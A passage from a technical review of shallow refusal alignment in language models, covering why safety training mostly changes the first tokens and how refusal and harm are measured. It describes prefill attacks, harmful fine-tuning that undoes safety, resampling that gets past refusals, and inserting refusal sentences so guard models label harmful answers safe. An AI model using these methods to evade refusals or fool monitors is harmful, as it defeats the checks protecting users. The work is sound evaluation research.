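Step 4 requires later predictions, including less confident ones, to stay the same while training changes the early ones. Predictions in the measured range are easy to change. Lowering a token's logit by 1 reduces a probability of 0.98 only to about 0.95, but it reduces a probability of 0.5 to about 0.27.

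A larger gradient per token doesn't by itself mean that the first few tokens dominate the update, because there are far more later tokens. In a 325-token refusal, if the first five tokens each have a gradient of 0.98, their gradients total 4.9. The gradients of the other 320 tokens would total 160 at 0.5 each, and 6.4 even at 0.02 each. These sums overstate the combined effect, since gradients from different tokens can point in different directions and partly cancel.

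The limit on the size of the updates may also rule out the large change needed in the first token. Suppose later tokens have probabilities of 0.98 and the theorem allows their distribution to shift by 0.05. The theorem then limits how far the parameters can move in total. If the first token's logits are no more sensitive to the parameters than later ones, the same limit caps the rise in any first-token probability at about 0.09, so "Sorry" could not go from 0.02 to 0.98. Lyu and colleagues assume that the early tokens have been successfully aligned, so the theorem doesn't show that one training run can produce both a large change in the early tokens and a small change in later ones.

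Larger gradients may still explain why refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens. Surprising tokens produce larger gradients, and a refusal's first word is probably among its most surprising. Qi and colleagues observed this link while training in the opposite direction, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The loss and the gradient were both largest at the first few tokens, where the aligned model would normally have begun a refusal. Its harmful-response rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates. This shows how unevenly fine-tuning can undo safety training across tokens, but Qi and colleagues did not measure the gradients during the original safety training.

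The theorem therefore explains less than it seems to. The measured probabilities support a difference of perhaps twofold per token, which could make training change the opening tokens more than later ones but does little to explain why later behaviour stays close to the base model's.

### Predictability or position

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (AAAI 2026), also blame weak gradients at later tokens, but they argue that these positions are undertrained because they come late. In their view, later tokens depend on longer stretches of text, which dilutes the gradient. Early tokens also influence every prediction after them, so the parameters that affect early tokens collect updates from many terms of the loss. An earlier version, *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), calls the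 resulting pattern inevitable.

Both causes are doubtful as explanations of refusal. In a transformer, the type of network behind these models, every position passes through the same number of layers, so a later prediction doesn't have a longer direct route back to the parameters. Early tokens do affect later predictions, but the resulting extra updates train the model to predict the later tokens correctly and don't particularly favor opening with "Sorry". Pretraining uses the same next-token loss, yet models learn from it to stay coherent over long texts.

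Bach and colleagues define a measure of gradient size at each position but report no values for it. Their evidence comes from comparing finished models. They count "base-favored tokens", which are possible next tokens that the base model considers more probable than the aligned model does. With harmful requests and openings, there were about 45 such tokens at the first three positions and about 35 from the fifteenth position on. With harmless requests, there were about 30 and 25, respectively.

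These counts are highest at the start of the answer, where training changed the model most, so they don't show that the later positions are undertrained. Bach and colleagues attribute the early counted tokens to competition between old and new preferences and the later ones to insufficient training, and the count alone can't confirm either explanation. Most of the counted tokens are punctuation and formatting. The comparison also pairs the Llama-3.1-8B base model with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an aligned model from a different release, so some of the differences may be unrelated to safety.

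Bach and colleagues found that penalising tokens the base model favors during generation cut harmful responses from 47.5% to 0.2% after a four-token harmful opening. This is good evidence that the remaining base-model preferences matter. It doesn't show whether weak gradients left those preferences in place, because the penalty would work equally well if the training data had never covered those contexts.

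The two explanations differ on tokens that come late in a response and that the model gives low probability. Lyu and colleagues' account predicts a large gradient for such a token because it is improbable, while Bach and colleagues' account predicts a small one because it is far from the start. A direct test would record gradients throughout refusal training and compare tokens of equal probability at, say, positions 3 and 200. If the later tokens still had much smaller gradients, position would matter in its own right, but if the difference disappeared, probability would be enough to explain why later tokens get smaller gradients.

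Neither paper reports that test, but two results favour predictability. In the first, Lyu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on the same 256 requests and refusals in two ways. One model saw each refusal at the start of the answer, and the other saw it after 50 tokens of a harmful response. They then gave each model new requests with a 25-token harmful opening to the answer and checked whether a refusal phrase appeared in the next 50 tokens. No refusal phrase appeared in 75.3% of the first model's answers, compared with 3.8% of the second's. A model can evidently learn from a refusal that begins at the fifty-first token. Bach and colleagues could reply that the late refusal's gradient was weak but ten passes through the data made up for it. Even so, the difference is hard to reconcile with the claim that the pattern follows inevitably from next-token training.

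The other result comes from *ShallowDefend* (2026), which trains a model to write an assessment of the request before a token that records its decision. This training changed the model's predictions most around the decision token, not in the first few tokens of the output. The paper doesn't measure gradients, and its output format is unusual. But if being late in the output were the main obstacle to change, the start of the assessment should have changed most.

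Both results also fit the simpler explanation from missing contexts, which is that training changes behaviour where the data contain a decision to refuse, and ordinary refusal data contain that decision only at the start. This explanation is also incomplete, because a model uses the same parameters at every position, so learning to refuse at the first token could in principle carry over to the fiftieth. Young expects such training to change later predictions to some extent, but without making the model any more likely than the base model to refuse after a harmful opening. Checking this requires measuring, at each position in the response, how far the aligned model's predictions differ from the base model's and how likely each model is to start refusing. If the predictions differ at later positions but the chance of refusing doesn't, the training has affected the later tokens without making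 them safer.

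## Scoring answers that mix refusal and harmful content

Measuring how often a model refuses, whether at the first token or the fiftieth, requires a rule for what counts as a refusal. The choice of rule matters a lot when some answers both refuse and comply, as two of the four bakery answers did, and hardly matters when every answer does only one or the other.

### One hundred answers, three scores

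Suppose developers send a model 100 harmful requests. Sixty answers are clean refusals, 15 refuse but then give the harmful content, and 5 are late refusals. Another 5 decline in words that aren't on any list of stock phrases, like the bakery assistant's "That one stays in the kitchen." The other 15 comply in full.

| Kind of answer | Number | Refusal phrase at the opening | Refusal phrase anywhere | Reading the content |
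|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean refusal | 60 | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Refusal followed by compliance | 15 | Safe | Safe | Harmful |
| Late refusal | 5 | Harmful | Safe | Harmful |
| Refusal in unusual words | 5 | Harmful | Harmful | Safe |
| Full compliance | 15 | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful |
| **Reported as harmful** | | **25%** | **20%** | **35%** |

Scoring answers by their openings mislabels 20 of them, passing 15 harmful answers and flagging 5 safe ones. These errors partly cancel, so the score is only 10 points too low. Searching the whole answer for a refusal mislabels 25, because it also passes harmful answers with late refusals.

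Phrase matching is even more misleading when a team compares two versions of a model. Suppose further training makes the 15 full compliances open with an apology before giving the same content. The opening-phrase score falls from 25% to 10% and the phrase-anywhere score from 20% to 5%, but the true figure is still 35%. Training that mostly changes the first few tokens could easily have this effect, so phrase matching is a particularly bad way to judge refusal training.

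On harmless requests, the same mistake makes a model look too cautious, because an answer that opens with a refusal phrase and then helps the user is counted as over-refusal.

### How wrong phrase matching is in practice

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) compared phrase matching at the start of answers with the verdicts of two language-model judges. Phrase matching put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, but the judges put it at only 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Claude Opus 5, phrase matching gave a lower rate than the judges did, 7.0% against 11.5%, because that model opens its refusals conversationally.

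These gaps imply that at least 36% of GPT-5 mini's phrase matches weren't refusals, and that at least 39% of Opus 5's refusals didn't match a phrase. Phrase matching makes GPT-5 mini look almost five times as likely to refuse as Opus 5, but the judges' figures make it less than twice as likely. Because most of the requests were harmless, the gaps show how often phrase matching mislabels refusals but don't measure how much harmful content it hides.

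A longer list of phrases helps, but not equally for every model. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate list for each of seven open models, combining standard refusal openings with others found in the model's own refusals. Judged against a majority vote of three guard models, the lists still missed between 2.5% of refusals (Llama-3.1-8B) and 20.3% (Qwen2.5-7B). In the example above, the equivalent figure is 7.7% (5 of the 65 answers that decline without giving any content).

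Most of the refusals that the lists missed opened with a deflection, pushback or an unlisted refusal phrase. Only 4.3% began as if complying and declined later. Late refusals may be more common than this, because Howard and colleagues stopped every answer at 128 tokens and didn't supply harmful openings. A prefix test, which does supply them, would probably produce more late refusals.

Phrase matching can also work well. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) compared a phrase matcher with three language-model judges on 150 answers, and the two methods agreed on 97.3%. All four disagreements were hedged refusals that the matcher missed. It never labelled an answer a refusal when the judges didn't, though with 150 answers the true rate of that error could still be about 2%, which is far below the 12-point gap for GPT-5 mini. A phrase matcher's accuracy therefore depends on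 how a model words its answers, so a team has to check it again for each model.

### What a language-model judge adds

A language model that judges the whole answer can recognise a refusal in unusual words and notice content that follows an apology, but its verdict still depends on what the evaluator asks. If the evaluator asks whether the tested model refused, the judge could classify each of the 20 mixed answers in the example as a refusal or not. The refusal rate could then be anywhere from 65% to 85%, and an evaluator who treated all other answers as harmful would report a harmful-response rate between 15% and 35%. Asking whether the answer gave harmful content avoids most of this ambiguity.

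Judges make mistakes too. Kim and Kim's comparison of training answers showed that changing the judge can remove an apparent difference in safety. Weidener and colleagues had a worse problem when they had to replace two of their three judges for a follow-up test. One replacement labelled 58.1% of the answers "non-responsive", a category for answers with no substantive content, while the other two judges used that label for 17.3% and 10.5%. The researchers read the affected answers and found long technical text. Including non-responsive answers in the refusal rate would have counted this judge's mistakes as refusals, so they left the category out for that test.

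In the main test, the original three judges gave three different labels to only 2% of answers. In all but one of those 257 cases, the final label was still some kind of refusal or non-response. This agreement is reassuring, but all three judges could share the same error, and only human readers can check for that.

### Partial compliance and misranked models

RefusalBench tests whether a model's refusal rate is a good guide to its safety. Weidener and colleagues wrote 141 research requests about protein design, in 47 sets of three. Within a set the task is the same, but the subject is harmless, borderline or dual-use. Nineteen models answered each request five times, and the judges gave each answer one of five labels:

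- full compliance
- partial compliance, which addresses the task but hedges and leaves out important parts
- indirect refusal, which deflects or answers a modified version of the task
- direct refusal
- non-responsive

Partial compliance made up 15.8% of all answers. Nine of the 18 frontier models refused fewer than half of the dual-use requests and partially complied with at least a tenth of them. (The nineteenth model was an older open one, included for comparison.) Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest rate of partial compliance on these requests, at 64.3%. It refused 17.0% and complied fully with 16.2%. A yes-or-no refusal score would have to count the partially compliant answers as either refusals or compliance.

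The choice of definition can change a model's score a great deal. Weidener and colleagues themselves define "strict refusal" differently in different parts of the paper. Here is what several definitions give for the same set of GPT-5.4 Mini's answers to dual-use requests:

| What counts as a refusal | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Direct refusals and non-responsive answers | 31.0% |
| Direct and indirect refusals | 42.1% |
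| Direct refusals, indirect refusals and non-responsive answers | 45.9% |
| Everything except full compliance | 67.2% |

Counting partial compliance as refusal barely changes the overall ranking of models. The rankings with and without this change have a correlation of 0.997 across all requests. For dual-use requests alone, the correlation is about 0.90, based on the published breakdown. DeepSeek R1 moves the most in the dual-use ranking, from last place to eleventh, because it refused none of the dual-use requests but partially complied with 36.2% of them.

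The misranking in the paper's title comes mainly from models that refuse harmless and risky requests alike. Weidener and colleagues measure how well a model separates them with Youden's *J*:

$$J = P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{dual-use request}) - P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{harmless request})$$

A model scores 0 if it refuses everything or refuses nothing. A second version of the score replaces the dual-use requests with 15 requests that have an explicitly harmful aim and no legitimate framing.

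| Model | Refusal rate, all requests | Harmless | Dual-use | *J*, dual-use | *J*, explicitly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.038 | 0.085 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 | 0.970 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.132 | 0.922 |

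Kimi K2.6 has the highest refusal rate but hardly distinguishes between the two kinds of request. Grok 4.20 ranks seventh by refusal rate but has the best *J* on dual-use requests. Opus 4.7's refusal rate is 16 points higher than Opus 4.6's, almost entirely because the newer model refused more harmless requests.

*J* also has a weakness, because it counts every refusal of a dual-use request as correct. Those requests had a legitimate research purpose, so some may have deserved an answer. Gemini's score depends almost entirely on this assumption. Gemini looks poorly calibrated if it should have refused the dual-use requests, and very well calibrated if only the 15 explicitly harmful ones are considered.

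Weidener and colleagues also used a weaker method to score answers to the explicitly harmful requests. They matched phrases in the first 600 characters, so an answer that refused and then complied would pass. The Claude models' refusals of those requests all came from filters on Anthropic's service, not from the models.

RefusalBench also doesn't show how dangerous the partial answers were. They could range from complete instructions with a disclaimer to harmless information on a related subject. In the nine models with frequent partial compliance, only 32.4% of the partial answers to dual-use requests cited a safety concern, so many of the omissions may have been unrelated to safety.

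### Guard models that take refusal wording as a sign of safety

Guard models can mislabel mixed answers, though they are an obvious choice for scoring large numbers of answers. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) inserted a refusal sentence into answers labeled harmful by human annotators or in existing datasets. They changed nothing else and checked whether a guard model's label switched from harmful to safe.

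They tried three refusal sentences on each answer and counted the answer if any of them switched the guard's label. As a control, they did the same with three sentences that weren't refusals: one introduced the answer, one mentioned safety and one stated an unrelated fact. These are the results for six of the nine guards, with the sentence at the start of the answer. All percentages are shares of the harmful answers in the test set.

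| Guard model | Detected before insertion | Switched to safe by a refusal sentence | Switched to safe by a control sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 67.4% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | 74.1% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 64.2% | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 75.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 81.2% | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 71.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |

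WildGuard missed more than half of the harmful answers it had originally detected. Neutral control sentences switched almost none of its labels, so the presence of an extra sentence doesn't explain the misses. The last two guards in the table differ from the control by about two points or less, so most of their errors may come from adding any sentence at all.

Placing a refusal sentence at the end of an answer also changed labels, switching 59.4% of WildGuard's and 39.1% of Llama Guard 3 1B's on another test set. An answer can therefore give all the harmful content, end with a refusal and still pass.

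Feng and colleagues think the cause is the training data. In WildGuard's training data, WildGuardMix, 10,651 of the 21,286 responses to harmful requests are refusals, and none of those refusals is labeled harmful. In GuardReasoner's training data, 114 of 19,750 refusals (0.58%) are labeled harmful. A guard can do well on such data by learning that refusal wording means an answer is safe.

The two guards trained on data derived from Aegis2, which has more varied safe answers, showed little effect beyond the control, which fits this explanation. But the guards also differ in other ways, and varied safe answers alone don't teach a guard that a refusal can contain harmful content. A better test would be to train the same guard twice, once with mixed answers labelled harmful and once without them.

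Feng and colleagues tried a different fix: without retraining the guard, they switched off the internal components most involved in the error. Averaged across seven guards, a refusal sentence at the start of an answer could switch 16.4% of labels before the fix and 3.4% after it. Ordinary accuracy changed little.

This weakness could also affect research that uses guards as judges. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* uses a majority vote of WildGuard, Shieldstral-3B and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. If two of them make the same mistake, the vote won't correct it. Feng and colleagues didn't test Shieldstral or that size of Qwen3Guard, so how often this happens is unknown.

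### Separate labels and conflicting rubrics

An evaluator who labels refusal and harm separately can record that an answer both refused and gave harmful content. In the 100-answer example, 65 answers refuse and give nothing harmful, 20 refuse but also give harmful content, and 15 give harmful content without refusing. An answer can also do neither, for example by offering safe general guidance or producing nonsense.

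Separate labels for refusal and harm don't solve the problem if the harm label is wrong. WildGuard produces both labels, and Feng and colleagues checked whether they changed together. When a refusal sentence switched WildGuard's harm label to safe, the refusal label changed from compliance to refusal in only 61.6% of cases, compared with 18.6% for Qwen3Guard-8B. Many of these answers were therefore labelled as safe compliance, so a team that reviewed only the answers labelled as refusals would miss them.

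Two labels also don't show whether the refusal came before or after the harmful content, or how much of that content there was and how detailed it was. An answer that gives half a recipe and then refuses gets the same two labels as one that refuses and then gives the whole recipe.

Published rubrics differ in how they score an answer that starts to give harmful content and then declines. The panel used by Howard and colleagues labelled some of these answers as refusals, which their main measure counts as successes. Feng and colleagues treat harmful content as harmful wherever the refusal appears. In RefusalBench, the closest label is partial compliance, which counts as a refusal only under the broadest definition.

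An answer that refuses and then gives the complete content fits none of RefusalBench's five labels well, because it explicitly declines, like a direct refusal, but leaves nothing out. The rubrics also disagree about answers with no usable content. One of RefusalBench's definitions counts non-responsive answers as refusals, whereas Howard and colleagues don't count incoherent text as a preserved refusal.

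Some of this disagreement reflects different aims. Howard and colleagues wanted to know whether a model that refuses under greedy decoding still refuses at a high temperature. Feng and colleagues tested filters that should catch harmful text. Someone judging refusal training needs to know whether the model withheld the harmful content, so the harm score should depend only on the content, and the refusal should be recorded separately.

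### A rubric for mixed answers

Before scoring, the team should list the pieces of information that would make an answer to each request harmful, and mark any that would be harmful on their own. A human or model judge can then answer four questions about each response:

1. Which listed pieces came before the refusal?
2. Which came after it?
3. How much of the list did the response give in total?
4. Was it specific enough to use, or only general?

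Here is how this works for the bakery, where the list contains the four steps of the recipe:

| Answer | Before the refusal | After the refusal | Total | Specific enough to use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean refusal | None | None | 0 of 4 | No |
| Refusal with a general remark that lemon cakes often contain zest | None | General remark only | 0 of 4 | No |
| Late refusal | 2 steps | None | 2 of 4 | Partly: it gives the number of lemons but not the amount of butter |
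| Refusal followed by compliance | None | 4 steps | 4 of 4 | Partly: the steps are complete but most quantities are missing |
| Full compliance | No refusal | No refusal | 4 of 4 | Partly, for the same reason |

The team also needs to decide in advance how much usable content makes an answer harmful, because a late refusal may come before or after the part that matters. In the 100-answer example, the harmful-response rate is 35% if all five answers with late refusals count as harmful and 30% if none do. Reporting the share of answers that leaked any harmful content alongside the harmful-response rate shows readers how much the rate depends on that decision.

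Recording whether harmful content came before or after the refusal also helps diagnose the failure. If it came before, the model stopped too late, and training on recovery examples might help. When harmful content follows the refusal, training the model to begin more answers with a refusal wouldn't help, because it already refused and then continued.

The judge should score the entire answer, not just the first 128 tokens or 600 characters. If a filter cut the answer off, the team should record that separately from a refusal by the model. Human readers should check every answer that the judge marks as containing both a refusal and harmful content. They should also check a random sample of the other answers, because the judge may miss some mixed ones.

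The insertion test from *When Refusal Looks Safe* is also an easy way to check any automatic judge. Evaluators take answers that people have confirmed as harmful, add a refusal sentence to one copy of each and a neutral sentence to another, and have the judge score both. If the refusal sentence switches many more labels to "safe" than the neutral one does, the judge will underestimate harm in mixed answers. Multiple-choice safety tests avoid this problem because they have no free text to score, but they measure something different, as a later section explains. Deciding whether a model is safe enough to release also means weighing these scores against over-refusal and general ability.

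## Measuring how far into an answer refusal still works

Evaluators can measure how far into an answer refusal still works by recording where refusals begin, comparing the aligned model's next-token probabilities with the base model's, or starting a harmful answer themselves and checking whether the model stops. These methods can give different results for the same model, because a large change in probabilities doesn't always make a refusal more likely.

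### Where refusals start

The simplest measurement needs only a set of answers. The evaluator finds the token position *s* at which each refusal begins and reports the share that begin within the first *k* tokens:

$$F(k) = \frac{\text{number of refusals with } s \le k}{\text{number of refusals}}$$

In an early result from *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, 478 of 480 refusals by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model from 2024, began within five tokens, as did 441 of 443 by the 70-billion-parameter version. The models almost never refused later than that, even though the 800 test requests were disguised in various ways to get past refusal, and in at least one type the harmful request emerges only partway through the answer.

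Not every model is this extreme. When the same researchers applied their own ordinary safety training to the 70-billion-parameter base model, about 20% of the refusal words came after the start of the answer.

*F*(*k*) covers only the refusals that happened. A model that always refuses at the first token scores 100% whether or not it could refuse at the fiftieth, because it never gets that far. The measure also leaves out the 320 answers in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct didn't refuse, which are the ones where a late refusal might have helped.

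### Divergence from the base model

A second method compares the aligned and base models on the same harmful text. The evaluator gives both models a harmful request and the first *k* − 1 tokens of a complete harmful answer, then compares their predictions for token *k*. Because the answer is already written, the evaluator can compare the models at positions that the aligned model would never reach by itself.

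The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the aligned model gives each possible next token *v* a probability *p*(*v*) and the base model gives it *q*(*v*), then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

It is zero when the two models make identical predictions and grows as they move apart. Suppose only two first tokens are possible, "Sorry" and "Sure". If the aligned model gives them 0.98 and 0.02 and the base model gives them 0.02 and 0.98, the divergence is 3.74, using natural logarithms. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which describes a way to train reasoning models for safety, averages this over a dataset at each position:

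$$\overline{\mathrm{KL}}(k) = \frac{1}{|D_k|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D_k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

Here *D*ₖ is the set of examples used at position *k*.

Qi and colleagues ran this comparison in 2024 on harmful answers to their 330 instructions. For both the Llama-2 and Gemma models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later, which is the pattern that defines shallow alignment.

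Low divergence at later tokens would not be a concern if it were measured on the text of a refusal, because a base model also tends to complete a refusal once it has begun. Similarly, the two models' predictions in *ShallowDefend* gradually converge after the token that records the decision, because that decision largely determines the rest of the response.

The main weakness of KL divergence is that it registers every change, including changes that have nothing to do with safety. Here are two invented changes at one position in a harmful answer, treating all other tokens as a single alternative:

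| What changed | Base model's probability | Aligned model's probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a line with a bullet point | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.76 |
| Starting a refusal | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.37 |

The formatting change has almost five times the divergence of the other change, but only the other change makes the model safer. This is a realistic worry because Bach and colleagues found that their base-favored tokens were mostly punctuation and formatting. They concluded that alignment changes a model's style and structure as well as its use of harmful words.

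One remedy is to run the same comparison on harmless answers. *SAVeR$^2$* reports a high, sustained divergence on safety data and a very low one on general data, so a general change of style can't explain the result. This control wouldn't rule out a style that the model uses only on sensitive subjects, such as putting a warning before each harmful step.

Some words may also have a high divergence wherever they occur. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) separates the effect of the word from the effect of its position. It compares a model with a copy of itself that has extra context, but the method would also work for comparisons with a base model. For each common token, it takes the average divergence and subtracts the average for all tokens at the positions where that token appears. If "However" averages 0.9 and its positions average 0.2,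 the word accounts for the remaining 0.7.

### Suppression of the harmful text

Per-token suppression asks a narrower question: how much less likely has training made the exact next token of the harmful answer?

$$\delta(t) = \log q_t - \log p_t$$

Here *q*ₜ is the probability that the base model gives to token *t* of the harmful answer, and *p*ₜ is the aligned model's probability for the same token after the same text. A positive value means that the aligned model gives the token less probability than the base model does. Because the probability of an answer is a product, its logarithm is a sum, and the suppression values add up to the change for the whole answer:

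$$\sum_t \delta(t) = \log \frac{P_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{aligned}}(y \mid x)}$$

The two invented models from earlier both made a 100-token harmful answer 500 times less likely, so the total suppression is about 6.2 for each. The model that took the shortcut has all of its suppression at the first token and none afterwards. The other has about 0.06 at every token, so its curve is flat.

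*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) used this measure to compare standard DPO with a staged version that starts with easier preference pairs and updates the reference model between stages. The comparison covered three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters and averaged suppression over 200 unsafe answers, up to token 128. Between tokens 20 and 100, suppression averaged 3.3 for standard DPO and 9.0 for the staged version. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the first makes a token about 27 times less likely and the second about 8,000 times less likely.

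By the standard of the invented model, which needed only 0.06 per token, even 3.3 should be plenty. But Kumar and colleagues also made the models begin their answers with text from a known harmful response, and a language-model judge scored the results:

| Model | No safety training: harmful responses | Standard DPO: harmful responses | Staged training: harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 88.2% | 41.6% | 29.1% |
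| Qwen3-8B | 88.8% | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 82.0% | 34.2% | 15.3% |

More suppression was associated with fewer harmful responses, but the models trained with standard DPO still gave harmful responses in 45% of cases on average. This is probably because suppression applies to only one wording. Suppose training cuts the probability of "Beat" in the bakery recipe's "Beat the butter with the sugar" from 0.5 to 0.02, a suppression of 3.2. If most of the lost probability goes to "Cream", the assistant writes "Cream the butter with the sugar" and the customer still gets the recipe. In the invented model, all the lost probability went to a refusal, so a very small suppression was enough. An evaluator who records suppression should also record how much probability goes to tokens that could begin a refusal.

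Two features of the experiment make the suppression figures hard to compare with others. The unsafe answers came from the same data source as the training pairs, and DPO trains a model to make answers of that kind less likely, so suppression may be lower on other harmful text. The starting models, used as the reference for measuring suppression, were released models with their refusals removed rather than base models, and a different reference gives different values.

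### The prefix test

The prefix test looks at behaviour directly. The evaluator supplies the first *d* tokens of a harmful answer, lets the model continue, and has a judge assess the continuation. With *N* test requests, the harmful-response rate at depth *d* is

$$H(d) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{the continuation of answer } i \text{ after } d \text{ tokens is harmful}\big]$$

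At *d* = 0, this is an ordinary safety test. A deeply aligned model's curve would stay low as *d* grows.

In 2024, Qi and colleagues found that the harmful-response rate of aligned models such as Llama-2-7B-Chat rose quickly from near zero to over 50% as the harmful opening grew. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested newer models with much longer openings, up to 2,500 tokens, and measured refusals instead of harmful responses. On AdvBench, a 25-token opening reduced the refusal rate of several models from about 100% to below 10%. These included gpt-oss, an open model that OpenAI had released two months earlier. Claude Sonnet 4, which they treat as more deeply aligned, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens.

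Deeper into an answer, refusal almost disappeared. After 500 tokens, Google's Gemma-2-9B refused 0% to 1.3% of the time on four sets of harmful requests. Later sections cover recovery training, which raises these rates, and probes, which can still detect harm in the models' internal activity at these depths.

### What the prefix test counted as a refusal

Zhang and colleagues searched the 50 tokens after the opening for phrases such as "I cannot". This method has all the problems of phrase matching, and a harmful opening makes some of them worse.

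Suppose the bakery's assistant has already given two steps of the recipe. If it continues, "The rest is up to the baker. Would you like to order one?", it has stopped giving the recipe, but the test counts this as a failure because the reply contains no refusal phrase. If it writes, "I cannot stress enough how gently you should fold in the flour," the phrase match counts "I cannot" as a refusal even though the sentence gives away the next step. Stopping without an apology may be especially common in models trained to give the most helpful safe answer, because their training doesn't depend on refusal phrases.

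The 50-token limit can also misclassify responses. A model fails if it refuses at the sixtieth token, but passes if it refuses at the tenth and then resumes the harmful answer.

A refusal rate below 10% therefore doesn't mean that more than 90% of continuations were harmful. When a judge assessed the content, Kumar and colleagues' standard-DPO models gave harmful answers 34% to 60% of the time, which supports the general finding. But those tests used different models and openings, so finding out how much of the gap comes from the scoring would require scoring the same continuations both ways.

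Later refusals also prevent less harm. The harmful answers that Zhang and colleagues used averaged over 3,500 tokens, so a 25-token opening is less than 1% of a typical answer and may contain nothing harmful yet. A model that refuses at that point prevents nearly all the harm, but after 2,500 tokens most of the answer is already written. A curve that counts both refusals equally doesn't show this difference, so the evaluator should also report how much of the listed harmful information comes after the opening.

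A reasonable approach is to show the judge everything, mark where the model's own text begins, and ask only about the information added after that point. Without the mark, the judge may attribute harmful text in the evaluator's opening to the model. If the judge sees only the continuation, it may miss the meaning of a fragment such as "and then repeat with the second one".

### Openings the model didn't write

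Zhang and colleagues took their openings from a different model, because well-aligned models rarely write long harmful answers. The model under test may therefore treat the text as something it didn't write. Research published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Claude Opus 4.5, when asked, detected 9% to 35% of openings that went against its preferences, with no false alarms. Models also often went back to their usual behaviour without mentioning that anything was wrong. Differences in style mainly affected whether a model flagged the opening, and differences in preference mainly affected whether it went back to its usual behaviour.

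This could bias a prefix test in either direction. A model that can detect that it didn't write the opening might refuse to continue it but carry on with a harmful answer of its own, so the test would overstate its safety. A model may also be less likely to break off from another model's fluent, confident harmful text than from the hesitant start of its own rare mistake, and then the test would understate its safety.

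### Newer models

Newer models are still vulnerable to prefill attacks. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested 50 open-weight models and found that all of them were affected and that larger models were generally no safer. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5, released in 2026, is slightly more susceptible to prefilled text than Sonnet 4.6 but better on most other alignment measures, so general progress in safety training evidently doesn't guarantee progress on this test.

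It has also become harder for outsiders to test how far into an answer refusal still works. According to the developer ProAndMax, in *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, Anthropic's developer interface stopped accepting part-written answers with Claude 4.6. This removes one risk, because users can no longer supply a harmful opening, but it also prevents outside evaluators from running the standard prefix test. The restriction doesn't stop the model from producing a harmful opening itself.

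### When random sampling misses the refusal

A model can miss its usual refusal by chance, because chat systems choose tokens partly at random. Howard and colleagues measured how often this happens in seven open models. They found which of 2,650 requests each model refused under greedy decoding, then drew ten samples for each of those requests at three temperatures. At the highest temperature, 2.0, an average of 91.9% of samples were still coherent refusals. The figure ranged from 84.0% to 97.9% across models and sets of requests.

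Those averages look reassuring, but a user can ask again. This table shows the share of refused requests for which at least one of the ten samples was a coherent answer that didn't refuse:

| Model | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% |
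| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

Even at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, Qwen2.5-7B gave at least one response that wasn't a refusal to about one in six of the requests it refused under greedy decoding.

These rates measure how often the models failed to refuse, not how often they gave harmful answers. Some of the requests were harmless ones that the models had wrongly refused, and an answer can fail to refuse without giving harmful content. The judges may also have missed some failures to refuse. When three of the researchers labelled 50 answers by hand, their majority label differed from the judges' on five, all of which the judges had called refusals.

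The models also had different sampling settings, so their results in the table aren't strictly comparable. Most sampling software discards unlikely tokens before choosing one. Qwen2.5's settings keep only the most likely tokens that together make up 80% of the probability, so if "Sorry" has a probability of 0.98 at a temperature of 1.0, the model always chooses it. Llama's default settings produced garbled text in nearly every sample at a temperature of 2.0, so the researchers replaced them. A team should test its model with the settings its users will have.

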